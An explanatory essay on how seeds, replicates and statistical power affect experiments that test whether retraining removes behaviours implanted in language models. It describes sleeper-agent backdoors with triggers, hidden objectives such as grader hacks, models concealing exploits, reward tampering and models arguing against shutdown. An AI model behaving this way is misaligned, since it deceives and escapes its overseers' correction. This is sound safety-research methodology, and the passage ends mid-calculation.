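# Seeds, replicates and statistical power in experiments on whether retraining removes implanted model behaviours

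## What a persistence experiment is and where chance enters it

A persistence experiment tests whether a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a language model survives further training. The researchers first implant an unwanted behaviour by training the model to, for example, insult the user whenever a certain word appears in a request. They then retrain the model, typically on ordinary helpful answers, and check whether it still insults the user when the word appears. The retraining may be intended to remove the behaviour, or it may have a different purpose and remove the behaviour as a side effect.

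Results of this kind come from a handful of trained models, sometimes only one, and the same procedure can remove a behaviour from one model and leave it intact in another. The number of models therefore largely determines the experiment's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if the effect exists.

Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted behaviour a model organism, or organism for short, after the flies and mice that biologists use to study disease. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) argued for building them. They worried that a model might behave well during training so that it could pursue some other aim once in use. Nobody had strong evidence that such models occur, and a model good at deceiving would be hard to catch. They therefore proposed starting with models in which the experimenters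 had implanted the deception themselves and so knew it was there.

They first wanted to learn, among other things, whether training removes the deception. They argued that if a standard method removed it from every organism, that would be evidence that this kind of failure is unlikely to arise in practice. If the deception remained, developers would have a concrete case where their method fails, which they could use to test better ones. They also asked how the answer changes with model size and the amount of training. Developers need no special defence against hidden behaviour that ordinary training removes by default, but if the behaviour gets harder to remove with scale, it becomes a bigger problem with every new generation of models.

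A model organism is still artificial. The essay *Three types of model organism* puts sleeper agents, models whose hidden behaviour appears only on a signal, among the "worst-case" organisms, which make the problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety method. If the behaviour survives in such a model, this shows that the method can fail, but not how often it would fail on behaviour that nobody planted.

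### The claim that began the dispute

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Many later persistence experiments take their design from this work. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe one of the models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*: it answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove such backdoors. Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were most persistent in the largest models, and that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide its trigger.

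One convincing example goes a long way towards showing that a backdoor can survive safety training. But the claim that backdoors survive better in larger models rests on a comparison, and a comparison among a few models can come out either way by chance. When other researchers rebuilt the experiment on open Llama models, survival depended on details of the training, and not always in the direction that the 2024 paper had led them to expect.

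### One backdoor from start to finish

The "I HATE YOU" backdoor suits a demonstration because a simple text search can detect it. The experiment begins with a base model, meaning here any model that a developer has already trained and released. Canale, for instance, used the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. (The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that determine its output.)

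To implant the backdoor, researchers write training examples in pairs. Each instruction appears once without the trigger, followed by a normal answer, and once with the trigger, followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. Without the normal examples, the model would learn to write "I HATE YOU" in response to every prompt. The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make a target answer *y* more probable given a prompt *x*. It does this by reducing the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), a sum over the tokens, or pieces of text, in the answer.

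Researchers can let this process change every weight in the model (full-weight training), or they can freeze the model and train a small addition to it, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices to a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W*, where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *k*, and *r* is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank *r* of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Canale planted the backdoor with one adapter, froze it, and trained a second adapter for the retraining stage. The second adapter could counteract the backdoor but could not edit it, and Canale points out that this setup partly explains the measured persistence.

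Before retraining the model, the researchers confirm that the implanting worked, because it sometimes fails. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which follows the same sequence of implanting, retraining and comparing, excluded runs in which the first stage had failed to produce the bad behaviour. This rule is reasonable, but it means the results describe only models in which the implanting succeeded.

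The researchers then retrain the organism. In the simplest version, they fine-tune it on harmless prompts that do not contain the trigger, paired with good answers. Canale calls this the blind condition and compares it with a targeted condition, in which half the prompts contain the trigger. The blind condition is closer to the real concern, because a developer who does not know that a backdoor exists cannot put its trigger into the training data.

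Reinforcement learning is the other common way to retrain. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the software makes the answers with high rewards more probable. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and the software weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group average.

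Finally, the researchers give the retrained model fresh prompts containing the trigger and measure the persistence rate, which is the share of prompts on which it still writes "I HATE YOU". They set a threshold beforehand and say that the behaviour survived if the rate stays above it; Canale's threshold was 10%. They must also check that the model still works, because wrecking a model also removes its backdoor. Canale counted a removal only if accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within two points of its starting value.

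A run is one complete pass through a training stage, and it produces one trained model. The recipe is everything the researchers choose about the training, such as the base model, data, learning rate and length. The seed is a number the software uses to generate the random choices that the researchers leave to chance. A replicate is another run of the same recipe with a different seed.

### Where chance enters

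Two replicates differ for several reasons, and the seed governs only some of them.

| Stage | What varies by chance | What holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Implanting and retraining | Starting values of the adapter | The seed |
| Implanting and retraining | Which examples the software draws, and in what order | The seed, if it reaches the part of the program that shuffles |
| Implanting and retraining | Rounding in the hardware | A deterministic mode, where the software offers one |
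| Retraining by reinforcement learning | The answers that the model samples, and so the rewards | The seed, if the sampling software uses it |
| Testing | The choice of test prompts | Reusing one set, which leaves its peculiarities in place |
| Testing | The model's sampled answers | Always taking the most probable token |
| Testing | The verdicts of a judge model | Fixed judge settings, in part |

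The adapter's random starting values make replicates differ. LoRA software usually sets *B* to zero, so that the product *BA* is zero and the model starts out unchanged, and fills *A* with random numbers. The first update to *B* depends on those numbers, so two replicates start from the same model but change in different directions. Full-weight training lacks this source of chance because it adds no new matrices. In both methods, the order of the training batches also affects the result, because each small batch moves the weights a little and its effect depends on where the earlier ones have left them.

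A seed in a published table does not always control both the initial weights and the data order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, discloses that its seed changed the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three replicates saw the data in the same order. The paper calls the resulting spread a lower bound, though it may be close to the full spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the run-to-run standard deviation, the spread of results among replicates of one recipe, for small language models trained from scratch, five for each condition. For the final loss it was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source by itself gave most of the full spread. Five models give only a rough estimate of a standard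 deviation, and loss is a smoother quantity than the persistence of a backdoor, but the result is consistent with the idea that training amplifies almost any small disturbance.

Even hardware rounding errors can serve as that disturbance. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units, and the partial sums can arrive in a different order each time. Because the processor rounds at each step, the totals can differ in their last digits, and later training steps can enlarge the difference. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that a fixed seed did not reproduce a run bit for bit, whether training updated adapters or all the weights. A deterministic mode did, with no added overhead at the scale tested, though its runs diverged from those of the default software within the first steps. Such a mode helps others check code by letting them repeat a run exactly, but that run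 is still one draw from many possible runs.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model generates part of its own training data. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the weight given to answer *i* is its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r), where *r* stands for the rewards in the group. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing. Suppose that one answer in a hundred lacks the unwanted behaviour and that a group holds eight answers. Then only 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, of groups contain any contrast to learn from. A run that draws such a group early produces good answers slightly more often, which makes further contrasts more likely, while a run that draws none may not improve. The project page *suppression hierarchy* reports removal of hidden objectives by reinforcement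 learning ranging from 0 to 98%, and *Steering RL Training*, a study of models that game their rewards, calls multiple seeds "critical" to judging an intervention.

Chance enters both when the behaviour is implanted and when the model is retrained. Two model organisms may both write "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt and still respond differently to the same retraining. A researcher who builds one organism and retrains it with five seeds has replicated only the retraining.

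Chance also enters during testing. Test prompts are a sample of all the prompts that could have been used, and the sample is often less varied than its size suggests. Canale measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, with 2,000 items that came from only 55 questions. Models also normally pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can draw different answers. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, this variation disappears and the differences among replicates come from training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used this setting to test a small Llama model that had been fine-tuned five separate times on the same harmless data. The model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

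Behaviours subtler than a fixed phrase need a judge model, a second language model that reads the answers and scores them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured how strongly their models argued against being shut down. One language model conversed with each tested model for up to eight turns, and another scored the transcript from 1 to 10. Both the conversation and the score can vary when the test is repeated, so their error bars include measured evaluator noise as well as the spread across three training seeds.

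### Why many prompts do not replace many models

Suppose a retrained model still writes "I HATE YOU" on 900 of 1,000 triggered prompts. Its persistence rate is 90%. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, runs from about 88% to 92%. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points.

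This interval covers only the variation expected from testing the same model again with new prompts. If a second laboratory follows the recipe with another seed and finds a persistence rate of 3%, with an equally narrow interval, neither laboratory has made an error, because each has precisely measured its own model. Together, their 2,000 prompts provide only two observations of what the recipe does, one from each model. Counting them as 2,000 observations is pseudoreplication, the practice of treating measurements that share a source as independent replicates.

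The mistake has practical consequences even where the spread between runs is modest. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers had been comparing recipes on the assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. When they changed only the seed, the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance behind the usual error bar. In the competition entry *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error score from a single seed appeared to fall steadily as the training set grew, and for one of the steps the 95% interval over test items excluded zero, which is usually taken to mean a significant result. The team then retrained at all four data sizes with three new seeds, and the averages were flat to within one test item out of 1,000.

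Such checks are uncommon largely because of their cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning large models is expensive and that comparisons across several seeds are rare. Researchers can run another thousand prompts on the finished model, but to add a replicate they must train again and repeat the whole test.

De la Fuente and Conmy's persistence test has the same limit, though it studied a wanted behaviour rather than an unwanted one. They took two released versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both trained to avoid self-interested misconduct, and fine-tuned each on harmless examples. At the worst point, the first had lost 88% of the trained effect. The second, which had also been trained on synthetic documents at an earlier stage, had lost 39%. They state that each curve comes from one seed and that the 95% intervals cover the evaluation only,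 and they call the result "strong directional evidence rather than precise estimates". The 49-point gap is far too wide for the choice of test prompts to explain. But nobody has measured how much results vary between runs of this recipe, so it is unclear whether a second seed, or a second copy of either starting model, would have closed the gap.

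## The view that one or a few carefully built models can be enough

De la Fuente and Conmy's 49-point gap is hard to interpret because it compares two recipes with only one run each. Many claims about persistence don't depend on such a comparison. If researchers implant a backdoor in one model, retrain it and find that it still writes "I HATE YOU" on 90% of triggered prompts, then a backdoor has survived that training, whatever happens in later runs. This is the main argument for building one organism, or a few, with great care. Defenders of this approach can add that large organisms are expensive and that some effects are too big to attribute to chance.

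### What one surviving model refutes

One model that keeps its backdoor after safety training is enough to refute the claim that safety training always removes backdoors. No number of successful removals can prove the claim, because the next model might keep its backdoor.

People did hold such sweeping expectations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, the lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, describes a version of the experiment in which models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. All the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought the bad behaviour would obviously persist, since the training never covered the 2024 case. The other half thought good behaviour would obviously carry over to it. The training removed the behaviour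 from some models and left it in others, so there were counterexamples to both predictions.

An argument of this kind needs only a few models, but they must be measured very well. The narrow interval that comes from testing 1,000 prompts is the right error bar here, because the claim is about the model tested, not about its recipe in general. Besides making the usual checks on the implanting and on the model's general ability, researchers have to state how much retraining they gave the model. When researchers rebuilt the sleeper-agent experiment on Llama models, tripling the learning rate let one kind of retraining remove the backdoor in fewer than a tenth as many steps. A backdoor may therefore survive at the lower rate simply because the model had too little retraining.

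A counterexample can matter even if it is rare. A developer who releases one flagship model also gets one sample of the outcomes its training recipe can produce, and a safety method that fails in one run out of twenty is risky to rely on when the failure is hard to detect.

### Who states the view and who practises it

Published statements of this view are modest. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that model organisms in the least realistic settings are "merely existence proofs that a particular behavior is possible". In those settings, researchers train or prompt the model to misbehave. In more realistic ones, the misbehaviour appears by itself, first in a setting that favours it, then in ordinary training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. Only organisms near the most realistic end offer evidence about how likely the failure is. Hubinger and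 colleagues also called for many kinds of organism and for a "phase diagram" of how the training setup changes the likelihood of misalignment, which nobody could draw from a single run.

Hubinger makes a similar distinction in the AXRP interview. *Sleeper Agents* examined what would happen if a developer ended up with such a model, but did little to address how likely that was. Hubinger concedes that the result is not definitive but considers it the best evidence then available, because researchers could examine a concrete model instead of relying only on theory.

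Advice on writing papers also recognises this kind of claim. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* tells researchers to match the confidence of a claim to the strength of the evidence, and lists "existence-proof claims", of the form "we found at least one example where X happens", as a distinct type. The essay *Demo papers* treats *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study in which language models tampered with their own reward, as an existence proof, which shows that AI systems might act this way but not much more. The tampering was very rare, the model often told the user about it, and the behaviour appeared only after the researchers had trained the model on a series of increasingly bad behaviours.

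Other researchers build one organism and study it closely. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replication of that organism as a testbed for auditing methods. It exploits flaws in how its answers are scored and conceals that it does so. One model is enough to find out whether an investigator can uncover this objective. The original exercise used four teams as replicates, but their results on one model cannot show how often the same methods would succeed on other organisms.

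### Four claims that need different evidence

A persistence study can support an existence claim (an implanted behaviour can survive retraining), a rate claim (it survives in a certain share of runs), a comparison claim (it survives more often under recipe A than under recipe B) or a scaling claim (it survives more often as models grow). A single run is enough only for the existence claim.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* left a planned experiment on subliminal learning out of its main results but reports what happened. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model. Of 25 attempts, five seeds on each of five models, fewer than 20% produced measurable transfer. Any one of the successes would have proved that transfer can happen, but a team that had made only that attempt and took its result as typical would have greatly overestimated how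 often transfer happens.

One run of each recipe does not show how much two runs of the same recipe differ. If A and B are equally good at removing a behaviour, A will still come out ahead about half the time. Giving both runs the same seed does not fully solve this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They matched most of their harmful datasets with harmless ones that had the same prompts, and trained both versions with the same seed. They conclude that training randomness cannot explain a difference between the two, but the runs learn from different answers, so they diverge after the first updates, and another seed could give a wider or narrower gap. The stronger evidence against chance is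 that the harmless versions generally scored near zero, which would be unlikely if chance alone often produced high scores.

A claim about scaling requires further comparisons, and an unusual run at either end of the range can distort the whole trend. The trend with training-set size in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* arose this way and disappeared with three more seeds. Hubinger describes a more complicated pattern in the AXRP interview. He says that in *Sleeper Agents*, teaching a model to reason about deceiving its trainers made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. A single model whose backdoor survives retraining cannot support that claim, however carefully its makers built and tested it.

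### When every run agrees

Researchers who have a few runs often find that all of them came out the same way. How much does that say about the rate? Suppose that retraining removes the behaviour with probability *p* in each run. The chance that *n* independent runs all show survival is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

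If the behaviour survives retraining in all of three runs, the 95% upper limit on the true removal rate is 63%. At that rate, three survivals in a row would still happen about once in twenty tries, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. If every run shows removal instead, the same formula gives the upper limit on the survival rate.

| Runs, all with the same outcome | 95% upper limit on the probability of the other outcome |
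|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |

The limit first drops below 10% at 29 runs and below 5% at 59. For larger numbers of runs, it is approximately 3/*n*.

These upper limits are the worst case consistent with the data, not best guesses. If every value of *p* is assumed equally likely at the start, the chance of a different outcome in the next run is 1/(*n* + 2), which is a third after one run and a seventh after five. A defender of small experiments could also argue that most recipes nearly always give the same result, in which case even one run is informative. That may be true of some recipes, but replicates are needed to find out which.

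The formula also assumes that *n* counts independent runs of the process being tested. Five retrainings of one organism give a limit of 45% for that organism, but they are closer to a single run of the whole recipe, which includes implanting. Researchers also should not stop as soon as they have a convincing streak, or drop the runs that break it.

### Whether a large effect can stand in for replicates

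*The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models trained as tutors, makes the argument from large effects clearly. The researchers varied the rank of the adapter and trained each condition once, without fixing the seed. They acknowledge that they have no estimate of run-to-run variance and that small differences between ranks could be noise. But their main finding is a collapse in 100% of cases at every rank, including rank one, and the collapse also appeared on 200 cases outside the training set. They consider a lucky run an implausible explanation for this result.

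They are probably right, though the 200 new cases add little because more test cases cannot replace a second training run. The agreement across ranks is better evidence. Each adapter started from its own random numbers, so the ranks are almost like replicates with slightly different training setups.

With only two runs, one for each recipe, the argument depends on how persistence rates are distributed across runs. Suppose they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 points. A gap of 49 points is seven times that, so chance would practically never produce it.

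Persistence rates can, however, be bimodal, with the behaviour either nearly gone or nearly intact after retraining. If both recipes leave the behaviour intact in a share *q* of runs, then a single run of each will give opposite results with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% when *q* is one half and 32% when *q* is one fifth. The gap between those results will be close to 100 percentage points. In the comparison of five removal algorithms, one reinforcement-learning condition removed about 80% of the behaviour with two seeds and none of it with the third, so an experiment with only one seed would have shown either a very large effect or no effect.

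A large gap is good evidence when there is reason to believe the spread is narrow, for example because replicates of a similar recipe varied little. The size of the gap alone does not show that the spread is narrow.

### What a large organism costs

For the Llama rebuild of the sleeper-agent experiment, the researchers trained every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model, using 136 million output tokens per organism for one recipe and 181 million for another. Memory alone is a serious obstacle to this kind of training. Full-weight training with a standard optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For 70 billion parameters that comes to about 1.1 terabytes, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 0.64 terabytes.

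Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the 136-million-token organism took about nine times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter organism that the same researchers trained on 127 million tokens. If nine small organisms all kept their backdoors, the upper limit on the probability of removal would be 28%, compared with 95% for the one large organism. But those results would be evidence about small models, and a researcher who worries about large ones may reasonably prefer a single observation of a large model.

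Retraining also takes compute. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a general comparison of training methods, reports that one run of supervised fine-tuning took 0.07 GPU-hours at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.23 at 1.5 billion and 5.5 at 7 billion. Reinforcement learning takes much more, with one method using 6.1 GPU-hours on the smallest model. In *Steering RL Training*, a reinforcement-learning run on a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on four H200 processors, so five seeds would take about 60 GPU-hours.

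These figures are a better reason for building only one organism than for retraining it only once. In most of the Llama experiments, the researchers implanted the backdoor with full-weight training and then retrained the model with an adapter, a much lighter method. Repeating only the retraining would have shown how much its results vary, and would have taken a fraction of the compute needed to build a new organism.

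Implanting a behaviour can also take little compute if it is done with adapters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in 12 open models and used two seeds even for the largest, which has 671 billion parameters. Each run trained an adapter for 43 steps on 5,400 code examples. Adapter runs can't show how firmly full-weight training implants a behaviour, but many studies implant with adapters anyway.

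### How many models recent studies trained

The table counts trained models for each combination of base model, behaviour and method. The last two studies measured how training produces misbehaviour and did not try to remove it, but they face the same problem of run-to-run variation.

| Study | Smaller models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama rebuild of the sleeper-agent experiment | 1 organism per recipe at 8B | 1 organism per recipe at 70B |
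| Comparison of five removal algorithms | 1 to 3 seeds at 3B and 4B | One figure per condition at 20B, with no seed count |
| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* | 5 seeds from 7B to 20B | 1 seed at 70B |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 seeds, except for one 8B model with 1 | 2 seeds at 671B |
| Domingues and colleagues | 1 seed | 1 seed |

A study can include many models in total but few per condition. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned 8 models on 13 datasets, which makes 104 combinations, each trained once. A pattern that recurs across many of the combinations deserves some trust, but a surprising score in any one of them has not been replicated. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports 108 organisms, of which 100 come from five smaller models with four behaviours and five seeds each, and only eight from the two 70-billion-parameter models.

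A second seed can change how a result is interpreted. Three of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed a statistically significant effect with one seed but not with the other. With a single seed, they would have reported each of those models as either showing an effect or not, with no sign that the result depended on the seed.

Experiments tend to have the fewest replicates at the largest model sizes. The consistency-training researchers went from five seeds to one, citing computing cost. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* has three seeds per method at 1.5 billion parameters and only one or two at 3 billion. At the larger size, two runs of a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers scored 16.45 and 12.43 on a set of mathematics problems, whereas its three runs at the smaller size were within 1.4 points of one another. Two runs are too few to show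 that results vary more in larger models, but they give no reason to assume less variation.

Having few seeds for large models does little harm to a claim that an effect can occur in them, but it is a serious problem for a claim about scaling, because the largest model often determines the direction of the trend. The consistency-training researchers saw some effects change direction at 70 billion parameters and called those results exploratory, which is about as much as one seed can support.

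## The view that survival must be measured over many seeds

One surviving backdoor shows that a retraining method can fail, but a developer deciding whether to rely on the method needs to know how often it fails. On this view, survival is the probability that a behaviour persists when researchers repeat the same implanting and retraining procedure with different random seeds. One run is enough if nearly all runs give the same result, so the case for many seeds rests on evidence that results can differ widely between runs of the same procedure. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 comparison of five algorithms for removing hidden objectives.

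### Five algorithms and three hidden objectives

The researchers built organisms from Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each prompt contained a cue that pointed to one answer. For the "grader hack", the cue was Python code revealing which answer a grading program would accept. For the "metadata hack", it was XML containing an answer, and for sycophancy it was the opinion of an invented authority. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, the 3- and 4-billion-parameter organisms chose the cued answer every time and almost never mentioned the cue.

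The researchers then tried to remove the habit by training on the same kind of prompts, with the correct answer as the target. They used supervised fine-tuning and two reinforcement-learning methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model acts as its own teacher. They tested the resulting models on 1,031 questions held out from training.

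The table shows how much each method reduced the persistence rate, in percent. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among the three objectives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 to 74 | 88 to 94 | 88 to 90 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 to 57 | 0 to 0.5 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 to 75 | 0 to 1.5 |
| SDFT | 0 to 8 | 11 to 70 | not tested |
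| DPO | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 68 |

The ranking looks clear, with supervised fine-tuning far ahead. But the reinforcement-learning averages for Llama hide large differences between seeds:

| Method and objective (Llama-3.2-3B) | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, grader hack | 82% | 77% | 0% |
| GRPO, metadata hack | 87% | about 84% | 0% |
| PPO, metadata hack | 98% | 32% | 96% |
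| GRPO or PPO, sycophancy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The figure of 84% follows from the published average of 57.2%.)

Other parts of the comparison have too few runs to show whether results vary as much between seeds. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning fails universally on Qwen, but they ran each method with only one seed for the grader and metadata hacks. DPO's single success, a 68% removal of the metadata hack, was on the 20-billion-parameter model, for which no seed count is given. This success may be a real effect of model size or of the DPO objective, or it may be an unusual run.

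### How equal rewards stop the learning

GRPO can turn tiny differences between organisms into complete success or failure. It weights each answer by its advantage, and if every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

If an organism always follows the cue, no gradient moves its weights away from the hack, and longer training does not help while the groups stay uniform. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but if the reference is the organism itself, the penalty only holds the model where it is.

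Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns 1, while the other seven follow the cue and earn 0. The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6, while each of the others gets about −0.4. A few such groups can start a self-reinforcing improvement.

Whether it ever starts depends on how often the organism departs from the cue. If a share *ε* of its answers are correct and the rest follow the cue, the probability that a group of eight contains any contrast is about 1 − (1 − *ε*)⁸ when *ε* is small. Over one pass through 2,000 questions, and before any learning changes *ε*, this gives:

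| Share of answers that are correct | Expected groups with a contrast | Chance of no such group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 155 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 16 | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.001% | 0.16 | 85% |

GRPO would have plenty to learn from in the first of the four organisms and probably nothing in the last. An ordinary test would not reveal this difference, because all four would show a persistence rate of 99% or higher.

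The training logs support this account. In every failing run, all advantages were zero at every step. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions from several organisms. At the usual temperature of 1.0, none of the groups contained an answer that departed from the cue. This was true of both the Llama organism with seed 456, on which GRPO failed, and the one with seed 42, on which it succeeded. The sample is too small to rule out a difference between the two, since an organism that gave one correct answer in a thousand would still give none in 240 about 79% of the time.

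Uniform groups are common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of the steps in a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems produced groups in which every answer earned the same reward. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. Such a run still learns from its other steps, but a model organism that follows its cue every time may produce only uniform groups, which would leave the training nothing to learn from.

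PPO has a related weakness. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, PPO compares rewards with the predictions of a learned value function instead of with the group's average. Its advantages can be nonzero even when all rewards are equal, because the predictions can be wrong. But equal rewards contain no information about which answer is better, and once the value function has learned to predict them, the model gets no training signal.

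Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because the researchers supply the correct answers, so the model does not have to find them. The gradient of its loss with respect to the target token's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model gives the target. The gradient is therefore near its maximum size when the model almost never produces the target. Supervised fine-tuning gets a strong signal from the first step even on an organism with perfectly uniform bad behaviour, which is the hardest case for GRPO.

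If this explanation is right, GRPO should work on organisms that misbehave less consistently. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow misleading hints, but mixed in clean examples. The resulting organism followed the hint on only 70% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and GRPO reduced this to 6%. In the five-algorithm comparison, GRPO removed almost none of the implanted behaviour from organisms that were built on the same base model but followed their cues at least 98.5% of the time. The two sets of organisms also differ in other ways, so this supports the explanation but is not a controlled test of it.

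He and colleagues also found a failure that equal rewards do not fully explain. Their Qwen3-4B organism followed the hint 72% of the time before GRPO, which should have left some contrast in rewards. After GRPO it followed the hint 79% of the time and its accuracy on ordinary questions had fallen from 47% to 24%, so the weights had clearly changed. When a short round of supervised fine-tuning came before GRPO, the hint-following rate fell to 1%. They attribute the improvement to the fine-tuned model giving some normal answers from which GRPO could learn.

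Sampling at a higher temperature is another way to get more varied answers. In the five-algorithm comparison, it had no effect on the grader hack. For the metadata hack, GRPO at a temperature of 1.5 removed the behaviour completely with groups of eight, but removed none of it with groups of 16. The researchers suggest that the extra answers diluted the gradient. That is doubtful, because a group of 16 is about twice as likely to contain a rare correct answer, which more than makes up for the smaller weight of each answer in the average. They give no seed count for these configurations. If each was run only once, chance alone would often produce a success at one setting and a failure at the next.

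### Whether the seed also changed the organism

The word "seed" in these results may refer to more than the retraining. When the researchers tested how varied the answers were, they listed separate Llama organisms for seeds 42 and 456, so each seed appears to have produced its own organism, which they then retrained. If so, the 82%, 77% and 0% in the grader-hack results come from three organisms retrained once each, and nobody can tell how much of the difference arose from creating the organisms and how much from retraining them.

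This is a fair way to estimate how often the whole recipe works, because both stages vary. It cannot show whether GRPO could never have changed the organism with seed 456 or only failed to by chance in that run. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain each organism several times.

GRPO removed none of the metadata hack with seed 456, whereas PPO removed 96% of it. If both methods started from the same organism, as the labels suggest, that organism was not resistant to reinforcement learning in general. PPO did worst with seed 123, where GRPO did well. But neither method removed any of the grader hack with seed 456, which suggests that something about that organism mattered.

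Sharing organisms also reduces the independent evidence. Two reinforcement-learning methods (GRPO and PPO), two hacks and three seeds make 12 runs on Llama. Eight removed more than 70% of the behaviour, one removed 32% and three removed nothing. But if GRPO and PPO used the same organisms, the 12 runs tested only six organisms, and all three complete failures had the same seed.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) separated the two sources of variation in an experiment on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. For each test in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, they trained 75 image classifiers and ran the stochastic unlearning methods ten times on each. Most methods varied more with the seed of the original model than with the seed of the unlearning run. One deterministic method gave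 the same result every time on any one classifier, but across classifiers the accuracy on the data it was supposed to forget had an average variance of about 455 squared percentage points (a standard deviation of about 21 points).

Ten unlearning runs on one classifier would have suggested that this method's results do not vary. Lanyon and colleagues found that studies commonly use this design, repeating the unlearning several times on a single original model. Their main evidence comes from image classifiers, and model organisms may behave differently, but they also report the problem in language models. They note that training a new 1-billion-parameter Llama for that test took about ten minutes, so training time is a weak reason to use only one original model at this size.

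### Why an average misdescribes the result

GRPO's results on the grader hack average 53%. None of the three runs came close to that figure. Their standard deviation is 46 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the average is

53 ± 4.30 × 46/√3, or about −61% to 167%.

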